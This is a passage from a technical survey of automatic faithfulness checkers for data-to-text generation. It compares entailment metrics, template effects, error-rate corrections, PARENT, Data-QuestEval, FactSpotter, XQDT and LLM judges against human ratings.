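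Both judges had designed the metric, so it matters whether other people reach the same conclusion. Huidrom, Dušek and colleagues (2022), in *Two Reproductions of a Human-Assessed Comparative Evaluation*, repeated the evaluation twice on the same 200 cases, first with the original two judges and then with two new ones. The table shows the number of cases out of 100 in which the judges sided with each party.

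| Judges | E2E: metric | E2E: script | E2E: neither | WebNLG: metric | WebNLG: ratings | WebNLG: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 45 | 34 | 18 | 42 | 51 | 7 |
| Same judges again | 48 | 36 | 16 | 40 | 38 | 15 |
| New judges | 44 | 41 | 15 | 35 | 59 | 6 |

("Neither" includes cases that the judges could not decide. Some rows add up to less than 100 because some cases have no label.)

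The main finding held up on E2E, where the metric was right in 44 to 48 of the disagreements every time, slightly more often than the script. On WebNLG, the new judges agreed with the crowd ratings much more often than with the metric.

If the judges' shares hold for all the disagreements, and the metric and the reference were both right whenever they agreed, accuracy would rise to about 95% on E2E with four verdicts, and to between 85% and 87% on WebNLG. The second assumption is generous, since the metric and the ratings can be wrong in the same way, and nobody reread the cases in which they agreed.

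The judgments of individual texts also varied more than the totals show. The original judges gave the same answer as in 2020 for only 50 of the 100 WebNLG cases, barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.14). The new judges matched the 2020 answers in 73 cases. On E2E, both pairs matched them in 81. This was partly because the original study had no written instructions. The two judges in 2020 had also split the cases between them without recording who took which, so many cases probably went to a different person the second time.

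The judges' explanations for the metric's mistakes were even harder to reproduce. In 2020, the judges blamed poor templates in 22 of the WebNLG cases, and Dušek and Kasner called the templates a weak point of their method. The new judges blamed templates in only five. The number of faulty texts that the metric had accepted for no obvious reason rose from 8 in the original study to 25 when the same judges repeated it, and to 28 with the new judges.

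One of these texts is about a football club that Levan Khomeriki manages and Aleksandre Guruli plays for. The generated sentence, "fc dinamo batumi was at levan khomeriki and manages aleksandre guruli", contains every name but gets both relations wrong, and the metric labelled it OK.

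## Can an entailment metric be trusted on a schema it has not met?

An entailment metric needs some checking by hand before it can be trusted on a new schema. A change of schema can affect the metric even though the entailment model never trains on data-to-text examples. A property without a template gets the backoff pattern "The [property] of [subject] is [object]", which turns E2E's type of venue into "The eat type of Blue Spice is pub". For such properties, the metric depends on the property's label, just as the generator does.

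Metrics for machine translation have a related weakness. For *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected about 25,000 expert judgments of biomedical translations. Metrics fine-tuned on human ratings of news and other general text had a much smaller lead over simple overlap scores such as BLEU on these translations than on familiar text. Metrics that use a pretrained model without training on ratings showed no such gap. The entailment metric hasn't trained on ratings of data-to-text output either, so it is more likely to fail at the step that converts the data into sentences.

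### What the backoff template costs

Dušek and Kasner ran the metric on the same 400 TGen outputs with handmade templates and with the backoff. Experts had found 38 of the outputs faulty. With handmade templates, the metric flagged 36 of the faulty texts and seven correct ones. With the backoff, it flagged 37 faulty texts and 103 texts in all. The backoff counts are calculated from its published recall (the share of faulty texts that the metric flags) and precision (the share of flagged texts that are faulty): 0.974 × 38 = 37 and 37 ÷ 0.359 = 103.

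| | Handmade templates | Backoff template |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty texts flagged (of 38) | 36 | 37 |
| Correct texts flagged (of 362) | 7 | 66 |
| All flagged texts (of 400) | 43 | 103 |
| Apparent error rate | 10.8% | 25.8% |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The true error rate is 9.5%. The backoff caught one more faulty text and raised 59 more false alarms. Dušek and Kasner don't say which attributes caused the extra false alarms, but sentences such as "The family friendly of The Cricketers is yes" are likely candidates.

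The backoff made less difference on the outputs from the E2E competition. The published figures imply that the metric flagged about 34% of these texts when it used handmade templates and 41% when it used the backoff. More of these texts were faulty, so there were fewer correct ones to flag by mistake.

On WebNLG, the choice of template hardly mattered, with a recall of 0.772 for the extracted templates and 0.760 for the backoff. This is weak evidence that the metric can be trusted on a new schema, because the extracted templates were often poor themselves. The nationality template was "[subject] was [object]", which works for "French" but produced "René Goscinny was French people" in the supplement. WebNLG's property names have also been edited, which makes its backoff sentences easier to understand than those from a raw database would be.

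### How a gap appears when the generator has not changed

Let e be the true share of faulty texts, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct texts that the metric flags. The metric flags a share r of the faulty texts and a share f of the correct ones:

flagged rate = r × e + f × (1 − e)

For the TGen outputs, this gives

handmade: 0.947 × 0.095 + 0.019 × 0.905 ≈ 0.11

backoff: 0.974 × 0.095 + 0.182 × 0.905 ≈ 0.26

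Suppose that a generator makes errors in 9.5% of its texts on both seen and unseen properties. If the seen properties have handmade templates and the unseen ones use the backoff, the metric will give error rates of 11% on seen and 26% on unseen properties. A paper would then report a 15-point loss on unseen data, although the generator did equally well on both. Nearly all of the difference comes from false alarms, since most of the texts are correct.

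*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same relation to LLM judges and shows when the reported rate is too high. For error rates, this happens whenever e is below f ÷ (1 − r + f). That threshold is 27% with the handmade templates and 87% with the backoff, so with the backoff the metric would overstate the error rate of almost any usable system.

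The reported rate can also be right by accident. On the 200 human-written E2E texts, the metric's 30 false alarms cancelled out the 30 faulty texts it missed, so its estimate of 40% was correct. The false-alarm rate was 25%, compared with 2% on TGen's output, even though the schema and templates were the same. So r and f also depend on how the text is written, and values measured on one generator's output may not hold for another's.

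Part of the gap between seen and unseen categories in earlier results may come from the metric. When Xu and colleagues used it on T5's texts, the share of texts with a reported error rose from 21.7% on seen categories to 32.3% on unseen ones. If the unseen properties had only backoff templates, and the false-alarm rates were like those on E2E, the metric alone could produce a gap that large. An effect of that size is unlikely on WebNLG, where the template made little difference.

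Some of the increase in errors that entailment metrics detect on unseen categories is probably real. Huidrom (2025), in *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, had people mark errors in texts from 15 systems, 13 of them from the 2020 WebNLG competition. Omissions, additions and repetitions were all more frequent on unseen categories, with the smallest increase for additions. These counts don't depend on the templates that entailment metrics use to turn data into text.

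### Correcting the rate with a small sample

Solving the relation for e gives a correction:

e = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from 1978 work on medical screening tests, corrects the error rate for the metric's mistakes. To use it, a researcher reads a sample of the unseen texts and calculates the share of faulty texts that the metric flagged (r) and the share of correct texts that it flagged (f). If the metric flags 30% of all the unseen texts, and the sample gives r = 0.974 and f = 0.182, the corrected error rate is (0.300 − 0.182) ÷ (0.974 − 0.182), or about 15%.

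The sample has to come from the new schema. Reusing old values assumes that the checker's error rates stay the same, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that they often don't. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an LLM judge to check recommendations from three catalogues. The judge was wrong 2.3% of the time on films from MovieLens, 7.5% on Yelp and 21.8% on Amazon. However, the sample doesn't need to contain the same share of faulty texts as the full set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied that share in a test of the correction and found almost no bias.

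A very small labelled sample is not enough for a reliable correction. The recommender study had only three labelled examples of one kind on MovieLens, and three of its four corrected rates there fell below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 labelled examples for each side of a comparison were too few for a precise corrected figure. In Lee and colleagues' example, a judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and a confidence interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 labelled examples, even with an unlimited test set.

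Their variance formula also shows when the correction is worth using. If someone reads 100 out of 1,000 unseen texts, and the true rates match those in the TGen sample, the 95% margin on the corrected error rate is roughly ±4 points with handmade templates and ±10 points with the backoff. Counting the errors in the 100 texts, without using the metric, gives about ±6 points. With the backoff, the correction therefore removes the bias but gives a less precise estimate than the count alone. For a schema with a few dozen properties, writing the templates is probably a better use of time than reading several hundred more texts.

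### When a label misleads the generator and the metric

An unclear label can cause the same mistake in the generator and in the metric. For the ambiguous property "parent", the backoff sentence "The parent of A is B" assumes one direction. If the database uses the other, the metric will pass a generator that makes the same wrong choice, which lowers recall, and fail one that states the relation correctly, which raises the false-alarm rate. A label such as FG3A is harder. "The FG3A of the player is 7" gives the entailment model little basis for accepting the correct statement that he attempted seven three-point shots, but a text that repeats the abbreviation will pass.

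An entailment model can score wrong relations too highly even when it has good sentences to compare. In *Mind the Labels*, the BART model that had no labels made semantic errors in 78 of 100 outputs, yet the average entailment probability of its outputs against the human sentences was 57%. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because an average probability is not a share of accepted texts, but the difference is large. Many of the guessed relations were evidently close enough to the true ones to seem compatible.

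Small changes in how triples become text can also affect other metrics. Huidrom compared 25 similarity scores with human ratings on 100 new pairs of data and text about people and cities, computing each score on the raw triples and again with spaces in place of the separator symbols. Replacing the separators raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.57 to 0.67 for BERTScore, which compares words by their vector representations, but lowered it from 0.40 to 0.13 for SacreBLEU, a standardised BLEU. None of the 25 is an entailment metric, but they also have to compare a record with a sentence.

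### Interpreted values, numbers and deliberate omissions

The metric would still make some errors even if every property had a perfect template. Of the 100 disagreements with the E2E script that Dušek and Kasner reread, 40 involved the interpretation of a value, like "cheap" for "less than £20". The script's developers had written these conventions into its patterns. A new schema has its own conventions, such as which blood pressure is high or which rating is average, and the metric has no access to them. The metric can also be too lenient. It accepted "a moderate restaurant" as a way of saying that the prices are moderate, but the script did not.

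Numbers are also harder to check when the text summarises them. A weather record may hold 40 temperatures, and a good forecast might say that it will stay below 8°C until Friday. To confirm this, the entailment model would have to compare dozens of templated sentences, which the ordinary sentence pairs used in training rarely require. The metric held up on larger inputs in WebNLG and E2E, but texts in those datasets mostly restate values one by one. Dušek and Kasner call the datasets limited and leave long texts for future work.

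The same forecast correctly leaves out most of the readings, so the omission check wrongly flags every good forecast. If the metric flags all texts, r and f are both 1, the correction divides by zero, and no sample can fix the result. Only the hallucination check is usable unless someone supplies a list of the facts that the text should mention.

That is the weaker half of the metric. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues compared it with human labels for E2E texts:

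| Human label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 92.7% | 86.4% |
| Something missing | 68.0% | 90.1% |
| Something added | 30.9% | 32.7% |

The result in the last row is partly due to the labels, because annotators hardly agreed on what counted as an addition (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10). Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also say that handmade templates make the metric particularly well suited to E2E and WebNLG, so its results on a new schema will probably be worse.

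### Records that contradict common knowledge

A checker may also treat true and false records differently. Kochelka and colleagues had two LLM judges score the faithfulness of the same texts from 1 to 5, where some texts described true facts and others described altered versions of them. Kimi K3 rated the texts about altered facts 0.05 points lower on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview rated them 0.18 points lower, which would suggest that the generators have a clear problem with false input.

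Human annotations of 648 texts suggest that much of this comes from the judges. Kimi scored texts about true facts 0.35 points higher than people did, but texts about altered facts only 0.16 points higher. This 0.19-point difference is about four times the penalty in Kimi's scores. DeepSeek's overall agreement with the annotators did not reveal the problem, since it scored within one point of them in 81% of cases on the sample used to tune the prompt. Its agreement fell sharply on new examples.

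A checker's average accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its mistakes favour one side of a comparison, and this applies to seen and unseen schemas too. The experiment tested LLM judges, not entailment models. Entailment models may behave similarly, because the MultiNLI annotators could rely on their knowledge of the world, but nobody seems to have measured this on altered triples.

### Entailment models for tables

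An alternative to templates is a model trained to compare sentences with tables directly. TabFact, a dataset from 2020, pairs about 118,000 statements with 16,000 Wikipedia tables and labels each statement as entailed or refuted. Checking many of the statements requires counting or comparing, as in "Canada won more medals than any other team". LogicNLG, a 2020 dataset for generating such statements, has a metric called NLI-Acc, which is the share of generated sentences that a classifier trained on TabFact labels as entailed.

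Training on TabFact's many different tables should help NLI-Acc with new column names. But TabFact has no neutral label, and its refuted statements are ones that the table shows to be false. A sentence that calls a team "popular" is neither entailed nor refuted, so NLI-Acc labels unsupported additions like this, the typical error of prompted models, as one or the other, and neither label is right.

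InfoTabS, another dataset of tables and claims, does include neutral claims. It also has a test set of tables about subjects outside the training data, the closest thing to a direct test on new schemas. The standard approach turns each cell into a sentence with the pattern "The key of title are value", which is almost identical to the backoff template. Later researchers replaced this pattern with more than 250 lines of handwritten rules, and *Mind the Labels* used a BART model trained to describe single triples. The table shows an entailment model's accuracy with each type of sentence.

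| Sentences made by | Familiar subjects | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| General pattern | 75.3% | 64.6% |
| Handwritten rules | 74.4% | 63.2% |
| BART | 74.3% | 63.5% |

Accuracy fell by about 11 points on new subjects with all three methods, and better sentences didn't help. This seems to conflict with the E2E result, where the template mattered a great deal. A likely reason is that the InfoTabS models are trained on tables in the same sentence format used in testing, so they can learn to handle awkward wording, while Dušek and Kasner's model had no such training. Fine-tuning an entailment model on templated data may therefore remove its sensitivity to templates, but it does not remove the effect of an unfamiliar subject.

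### Entailment models for long records

RoBERTa, the model behind Dušek and Kasner's metric, can process at most 512 tokens at once. A WebNLG graph fits easily, but in QUINTD-1, a benchmark of web records, Song and colleagues counted at least 3,163 tokens in every weather record and up to 8,076 in a chart.

Researchers met this problem earlier with summaries of long documents. SummaC, from 2022, compares each sentence of a summary with each sentence of the document. AlignScore, from 2023, trains one model on many tasks, including entailment and question answering, and divides the document into chunks of about 350 tokens. In their simplest form, both calculate

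score = average over the text's sentences s of [ the highest e(c, s) over all chunks c ]

where e(c, s) is the probability that chunk c supports sentence s. This works when one passage contains the evidence for a sentence. A claim about the warmest day of the week needs evidence from several chunks, and the highest score from any single chunk can't combine them. Splitting a JSON record can also separate a temperature from its date.

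Later models have improved on AlignScore with better training data. MiniCheck trains on synthetic pairs of documents and claims, and *FactCG* (2025) generates claims that require several linked facts. On a test of whether checkers connect such facts, AlignScore scored 14%, the MiniCheck versions 24% to 29%, and the best version of FactCG 34%. About half of the reasoning by both MiniCheck and FactCG still counted as disconnected. ClearCheck, which *InFi-Check* (2026) uses for comparison, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on several kinds of hallucination detection.

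Most tests of these models use ordinary documents. TRUE, a benchmark from 2022, combines 11 datasets of summaries, dialogues, paraphrases and fact checks. LLM-AggreFact, the usual benchmark in 2026, has 29,320 claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published checkers had a balanced accuracy of about 79.5% in November 2026. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected, so r − f is about 0.59. Even for the backoff template, r − f reached 0.79 on TGen's restaurant descriptions. The claims in LLM-AggreFact are much harder, but the low value matters when correcting the results, because the correction's uncertainty is proportional to 1 ÷ (r − f).

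Good results on documents don't guarantee good results on records. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found AlignScore's probabilities well calibrated on claims from long answers to questions, with an average error of 0.05, but the evidence was text. Length is a separate problem. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors, and all of them did worse on sources longer than 5,000 characters. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell by 0.09 to 0.23. Most weather records in QUINTD-1 are probably longer than 5,000 characters.

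RAGTruth, a widely used test, has a data-to-text part in which models describe businesses from JSON records. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) notes that hallucinations are much more common there than in RAGTruth's summaries and answers, and recommends reporting each task separately. When the tasks are scored together, a detector can do well partly by recognising which task it has been given.

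*ORION Grounded in Context* (2025), a paper from the company Deepchecks, tested an entailment-based checker on all three tasks. It reported smaller gains on data-to-text than on the other two, and attributed this to the difficulty of dividing formatted data into chunks and the small amount of such data in the training set. On the data-to-text records, the checker had high recall and low precision, the same pattern that the backoff template produced on E2E.

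## How do other automatic checkers compare with entailment?

Other checkers match words, use question answering, classify single facts or list individual errors. In one small set of ratings, the best of the trained verifiers agree with people clearly better than the entailment metric does. On larger sets, they usually have little or no advantage on single texts, and neither approach is consistently better at ranking whole systems. Added content remains the hardest error to find.

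### PARENT: matching words against the table

PARENT, which SPOR used to test new combinations of properties, scores a text against both its data and a human reference. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues designed it for references that don't match their tables (*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, 2019). They studied WikiBio, which pairs Wikipedia biographies with the fact boxes from the same pages, and found that 62% of the references mentioned something absent from the table. A system can raise its BLEU score by guessing that content.

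For precision, PARENT takes every sequence g of one to four words in the text. A sequence gets full credit if it occurs in the reference. Otherwise, its credit is

w(g) = words of g that occur in the table ÷ words in g

Recall has two parts. One is the share of the reference's sequences that the text repeats, with each sequence weighted by w(g) so that content missing from the table hardly counts. The other is the share of the table's values that the text contains. PARENT combines them as

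recall = (recall of the reference)^(1 − λ) × (recall of the table)^λ

where a larger λ gives the table more weight. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

In one example, the table gives Michael Dahlquist's dates, his birthplace and his occupation, and the reference adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm. Three invented texts all state his dates correctly and then describe him differently:

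| Description in the text | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| a drummer | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the text with the false band first. PARENT ranks it last, but only 0.06 below a text with no errors. Counting words also gives credit for partly wrong names. If a text says that John Blaha was born in San Diego, the sequence "San Diego" gets half credit because "San" is in the data. Semantic drift is even harder to detect, since changing "born in" to "lived in" replaces only one word. The "entailed" in PARENT's full name (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) refers to this word matching, not to an inference model.

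Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 human choices between pairs of texts. PARENT's scores for whole systems had an average correlation of 0.84 with these preferences, against 0.48 for BLEU. On individual pairs, PARENT matched the human choice about 60% of the time and BLEU 56%, while guessing would give 50%. PARENT can therefore help rank systems, but it is a poor check on a single text. Its performance also depends on the schema. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between PARENT and crowd ratings of quality across 21 E2E systems, compared with 0.58 for BLEU. This may be partly because good restaurant descriptions rarely contain values such as the "yes" in "family friendly: yes".

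### Data-QuestEval: asking questions

*Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) checks a text against its data using generated questions. One model writes questions about the text and another tries to answer them from the data, which should expose added content. The models then write questions about the data and look for the answers in the text, which should expose omissions. The score is the average similarity between the expected and actual answers, measured with BERTScore, so "French" can count as a match for "France".

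Question-answering models for tables are scarce, so the researchers made their own training data:

1. They trained a question writer on SQuAD, a collection of questions about ordinary text.
2. They used it to write questions and answers about the human texts in a data-to-text training set.
3. They paired these questions with the records that the texts describe.
4. They fine-tuned T5 on the result, so that it could ask and answer questions about the records themselves.

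In one example, the data lists James Craig Watson as the discoverer of the asteroid 101 Helena and peritonitis as his cause of death. A faulty text gets his name wrong and adds that he died in California. The question of where he died has no answer in the data, so that question scores zero. A user can see which question caused a low score.

Step 2 needs human texts for the new schema. Rebuffel and colleagues tested the models without such texts by training them on E2E, which covers only restaurants. On WebNLG, the correlation with human ratings of meaning was 0.72, compared with 0.74 for the version trained on WebNLG. On WikiBio's larger tables, it was 0.16, compared with 0.18 for the version trained on WikiBio. That version was already almost useless there, though they call the decrease dramatic.

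Data-QuestEval did less well in a later test on E2E outputs. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues found that it flagged only 14% of the texts in which annotators had identified missing content, while the entailment metric flagged 90%.

### FactSpotter: one fact at a time

FactSpotter does the same job as the entailment metric's omission check, but its model is trained on triples, so it needs no templates. *FactSpotter* (Zhang, Balalau and Manolescu, 2023) fine-tunes a small language model to classify whether a text correctly expresses a given triple. The correct training examples are triples and human-written texts from an existing dataset. A program creates the incorrect ones, usually by altering the triple, for instance by making Simone de Beauvoir the author of *The Myth of Sisyphus* while the text still names Albert Camus. In about one case in ten, it deletes words from the text instead. The score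 for a whole text is the average over its triples, so it measures only recall. FactSpotter does not check for added facts or distinguish between a wrong name and a wrong relation in a rejected triple.

FactSpotter's accuracy on altered triples was 95% to 99% on five datasets, including 95% on one whose test properties were all absent from the training data. But the underlying counts show a problem similar to the backoff template's. On a WebNLG 2017 split with new triples, FactSpotter rejected 63 of the 8,657 facts paired with their human texts (0.7%). On the WebNLG 2020 test set, half of which comes from unseen categories, it rejected 663 of 10,300 (6.4%). A few of the rejected texts may really omit the fact. But if all the rejections were independent false alarms, a correct text with three facts would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm on the 2020 test set, compared with 2% on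 the 2017 split.

Zhang and colleagues then used FactSpotter to evaluate generators. It flagged a missing fact in 12.6% of texts on WebNLG 2020 and 5.8% on WebNLG 2017, and they concluded that the 2020 set was harder. False alarms could explain part of that gap, but not all of it, since most of the 20 lowest-scoring texts contained errors.

The same work shows that a metric can correlate highly with human ratings across systems without detecting the error being rated. FactSpotter cannot detect added facts, yet across the systems in the 2020 WebNLG competition, its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings of relevance, which measure whether a text adds anything. The correlation is high because systems that omit facts also tend to add them. The human ratings for coverage, which measure omissions, and relevance had a correlation of 0.93 with each other.

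### Training the entailment model itself

An entailment model can also learn to read triples directly. In *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*, Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent (2025) replaced the model's three labels with a single number for the strength of entailment. They trained it on WebNLG texts paired with altered graphs, for which they could calculate the correct precision and recall. The number estimates precision when the graph is the premise and recall when the text is the premise.

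Before this training, a multilingual entailment model that read the graphs directly had negative or insignificant correlations with reference-based scores such as BLEU. Afterwards, the correlations were positive. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned English version, MonoLR, with the template-based entailment metric. On single texts, MonoLR agreed less well with human ratings of precision and recall. It ranked the systems in the 2020 WebNLG competition better (a correlation of 0.77 against 0.66 for precision and 0.91 against 0.85 for recall) but did worse on the 2017 ratings and on E2E. The training therefore seems to replace the templates without making the metric consistently more accurate. MonoLR also gives only scores, so a user cannot see which fact caused a low one.

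### XQDT: a label for every fact

XQDT, published in August 2026, lists individual errors. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned open language models to read a set of triples and a text and write out each unit of information with one of four labels:

- *Correct*: the text expresses the triple accurately and completely.
- *Incorrect*: one element of the triple is wrong in the text, or the subject and object have changed places.
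- *Omitted*: the triple is missing, or at least two of its elements are wrong.
- *Extra*: the text states something that no triple contains.

A program counts the labels. Precision is correct ÷ (correct + extra + incorrect), as given earlier, and

recall = correct ÷ (correct + omitted + incorrect)

Their example has five triples about Marie Curie: her birthplace (Warsaw), birth year (1867), field (radioactivity), discovery (radium) and year of death (1934). According to the text, she was born in Krakow in 1867, moved to Paris, did research on radioactivity and discovered radium with her husband Pierre. Three triples are correct, the birthplace is wrong and the year of death is omitted. The move to Paris and the marriage are additions. So precision is 3 ÷ (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.50 and recall is 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.60. F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.55. The wrong birthplace lowers both precision and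 recall, the omission lowers only recall, and the additions lower only precision.

The training data consists of WebNLG and E2E pairs with artificial errors. To create an omission, a program adds a related or made-up triple to the data. To create extra content, it removes a triple from the data or appends a second text. For an incorrect fact, it replaces one element of a triple or swaps its subject and object. The researchers checked 180 altered pairs by hand. In 169, the error was valid and had the right label, and 154 had no further unlabelled errors. People wrote all the individual sentences, however, so the verifier is not trained on the misspelled names and odd wordings that generators produce.

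The table shows F1 scores (in %) on test data that the researchers made from WebNLG in the same way.

| Checker | Omitted | Incorrect | Extra, exact match | Extra, similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 81.7 | 78.1 | 18.0 | 72.8 |
| XQDT, Gemma 3 12B | 96.5 | 97.0 | 81.3 | 94.0 |

The 63-point gap on extra content exaggerates the difference between the fine-tuned verifier and GPT-5.1. For an exact match, the checker must write the missing triple just as the dataset does. The fine-tuned verifier has learned WebNLG's property names, while GPT-5.1 may write "spouse" where the answer key has "husband". The gap is 21 points in the last column, which gives credit for triples with similar meanings. Partial credit probably overstates both checkers' performance a little, and the fine-tuned verifier also benefits because the same program produced its training errors and the test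 errors.

### Do people agree with XQDT more than with entailment?

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues compared the checkers with three sets of human judgments. Soto Martinez and colleagues collected the smallest, 50 English pairs of data and text that people rated directly for precision and recall. The largest contains the ratings from the 2020 WebNLG competition. For both sets, the table gives rank correlations on single texts, first for precision and then for recall. The last column gives the F1 score for spotting E2E texts that annotators had marked as missing something.

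| Checker | 50 rated pairs | WebNLG 2020 | E2E, missing content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment metric | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.62, 0.62 | 77.5% |
| Data-QuestEval | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.56, 0.57 | 20.8% |
| FactSpotter (recall only) | –, 0.87 | –, 0.64 | 44.2% |
| MonoLR | 0.71, 0.64 | 0.59, 0.61 | – |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.81, 0.77 | 0.62, 0.62 | – |
| XQDT, Qwen3-8B | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.63, 0.64 | 75.7% |
| XQDT, Qwen3-14B | 0.60, 0.65 | 0.61, 0.63 | 75.5% |

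XQDT's clear lead on the 50 pairs almost disappears on the larger sets. With so few pairs, the entailment metric's true correlation could be from roughly 0.57 to 0.84. The lead also depends on the verifier. The 14-billion-parameter verifier did slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter one on the artificial errors (91.7% against 90.9%) but far worse on the human ratings, where it fell behind the entailment metric. A developer therefore can't choose a verifier by its score on artificial errors.

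Which checker ranks whole systems better depends on the benchmark. Across the systems in the 2020 competition, the 8-billion version had correlations of 0.76 for precision and 0.91 for recall, against 0.66 and 0.85 for the entailment metric. On the 2017 WebNLG ratings, the entailment metric did better, with a correlation of 0.95 for its F1 score against 0.85 for XQDT's. Those ratings cover only nine systems, so a few changed ranks could alter the result. The entailment metric also did better on crowd ratings of E2E texts, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.70.

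Correlations from different studies are not comparable. For example, BLEU's correlation with the 2017 WebNLG ratings of meaning on single texts is 0.51 according to Rebuffel and colleagues and 0.78 according to Efimov-Zhang and colleagues. Only the ranking of checkers within one study is very informative.

### XQDT on a schema it was not trained for

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also took verifiers trained only on WebNLG and tested them on E2E's restaurant records. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters did about as well as versions trained on both datasets. For recognising correct texts, the 8-billion version's F1 was 89.2% without E2E training and 89.4% with it. The entailment metric also scored 89.4%, but it used templates handmade for E2E. The smallest verifier, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 89.3% to 66.8% without E2E training.

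On extra content, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 27.7% when its answers had to match the key exactly and 80.7% when a similar meaning was enough. It often found the unsupported content but described it as a WebNLG triple where the answer key had an E2E attribute, which again showed how a verifier depends on its training schema.

KELM is a harder test because its errors come from a real generator. The researchers chose 60 pairs, ten for each graph size from one to six triples, and favoured rare properties. Three of the researchers then checked each error that XQDT had reported and added any it had missed.

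| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQDT, Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | 74.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 63.8% | 86.5% | 68.1% |
| XQDT, Qwen3-14B | 46.6% | 52.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 35.4% | 38.1% | 33.2% |

On these natural errors, the best verifier and GPT-5.1 performed equally well, both with a 95% interval for F1 of about 59% to 78%. The design probably favours XQDT, since the annotators started from its output. XQDT's training data also included KELM triples as examples of omitted facts, so the Wikidata schema was not entirely new to it.

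About three quarters of the 8-billion-parameter version's mistakes were false alarms, often over loose but correct wording. For example, one text said Rosewood was in the Division of Farrer, New South Wales, and a verifier did not accept this as a way to express the property "located in the administrative territorial entity". WebNLG's texts follow their triples closely, so a verifier trained on them may reject looser wording. The missed errors included semantic drift, as when the data listed the Heinrich Heine Prize among Max Frisch's awards but the text said he had been nominated for it.

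### Prompted judges

An LLM judge needs only instructions, which vary in form. Priyanka and colleagues ask yes/no questions, each with a sample violation and an explanation. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues use one prompt that asks for a table of extra, missing and incorrect triples, with examples of each.

With that prompt, the smaller judges reported far too many errors. On E2E, Gemma 3 27B accepted none of the texts that annotators considered correct, Qwen3-32B accepted 22%, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 46% and the entailment metric accepted 86%. Judges from the same company can also differ widely. On the artificial WebNLG errors, GPT-4.1 scored 30.8% on omissions and GPT-5.1 scored 81.7%.

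Judges also missed nearly all the unsupported elaborations in the 110-graph sample, and on QUINTD-1 they judged single texts much less consistently than they ranked systems. The entailment metric is also less consistent on single texts than on systems, but it is cheaper to run and its verdicts don't change when a commercial provider updates a model.

### Twenty-nine methods on an old and a new dataset

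A method may appear to perform well on WebNLG because its model was trained on the benchmark. Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (*Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, 2025) tested 29 methods on 100 pairs from the 2017 WebNLG evaluation and on the 100 new pairs that Huidrom used to test the effect of separator symbols. The methods included word overlap, edit distance, similarity between vector representations, trained scorers, and three LLM judges, used separately and combined. Three people rated each text's meaning from 1 to 3.

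The best correlation on the old data was 0.635, from the three judges combined. On the new data it was 0.733, from BLEURT, with the judge Command-r-plus close behind at 0.729. With 100 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.73 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.81, so the order of the top scorers is uncertain. Simple word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE and METEOR did clearly worse, mostly staying below 0.4 on both datasets.

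Replacing the special characters in the triples with spaces lowered the combined judges' correlation on the old data from 0.635 to 0.367 but hardly changed it on the new data (0.716 and 0.720). Huidrom and colleagues think the judges' training data included the old dataset, and that after the replacement the judges could no longer match its inputs to its outputs. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. If they are right, judge scores on public WebNLG data partly reflect memorised training data.

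The 29 methods did not include the two-way entailment metric, Data-QuestEval, FactSpotter or XQDT. The closest to an entailment metric was InferSent, which learned its sentence representations from inference data but only measures how similar two representations are. Its correlation on the new data was about zero. The researchers describe the best correlations, just over 0.7, as the current ceiling for the task. That holds only for the methods they tested, and their judge models were already old by 2026.

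### What a human standard costs

All these comparisons depend on human judgments, and a rating from 1 to 3 doesn't show which errors a checker missed. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had three annotators read each text, underline the wrong words, choose a category for each error and write a correction. The categories are wrong number, wrong name, wrong word, misleading context, not checkable and other. The researchers then merged the three sets of annotations by majority vote.

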